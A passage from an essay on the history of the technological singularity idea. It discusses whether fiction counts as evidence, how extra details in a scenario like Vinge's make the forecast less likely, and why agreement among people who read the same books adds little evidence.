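Yudkowsky came to insist that stories are not evidence. A hostile blog post, *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), complained that he and the futurist Michael Anissimov were dismissing fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. The two men were right that stories are not evidence, and Yudkowsky wasn't being hypocritical, because a person can get an idea from a book of stories and then look for better reasons to believe it.

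Knowing an idea's origin is still useful because it can help a reader decide what to check. The details that make a story more convincing make a forecast less likely to be true. If a scenario has five independent details, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 17 per cent. Because Vinge was a novelist, readers have good reason to look closely at the most dramatic parts of his essay, such as the machine that suddenly wakes up and the world that changes within hours, neither of which is necessary for superhuman intelligence to arrive.

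Where people got the idea also affects how much their agreement counts as evidence for it. Vinge thought that most people who considered technical progress carefully would come to the idea independently. If he was right, their agreement would be some evidence that it follows from the facts. But if people agree because they read the same books, their agreement adds little to what was in those books. Chalmers thought he had reached the idea on his own until he remembered *Mind Children*, and other people may have forgotten what they read.
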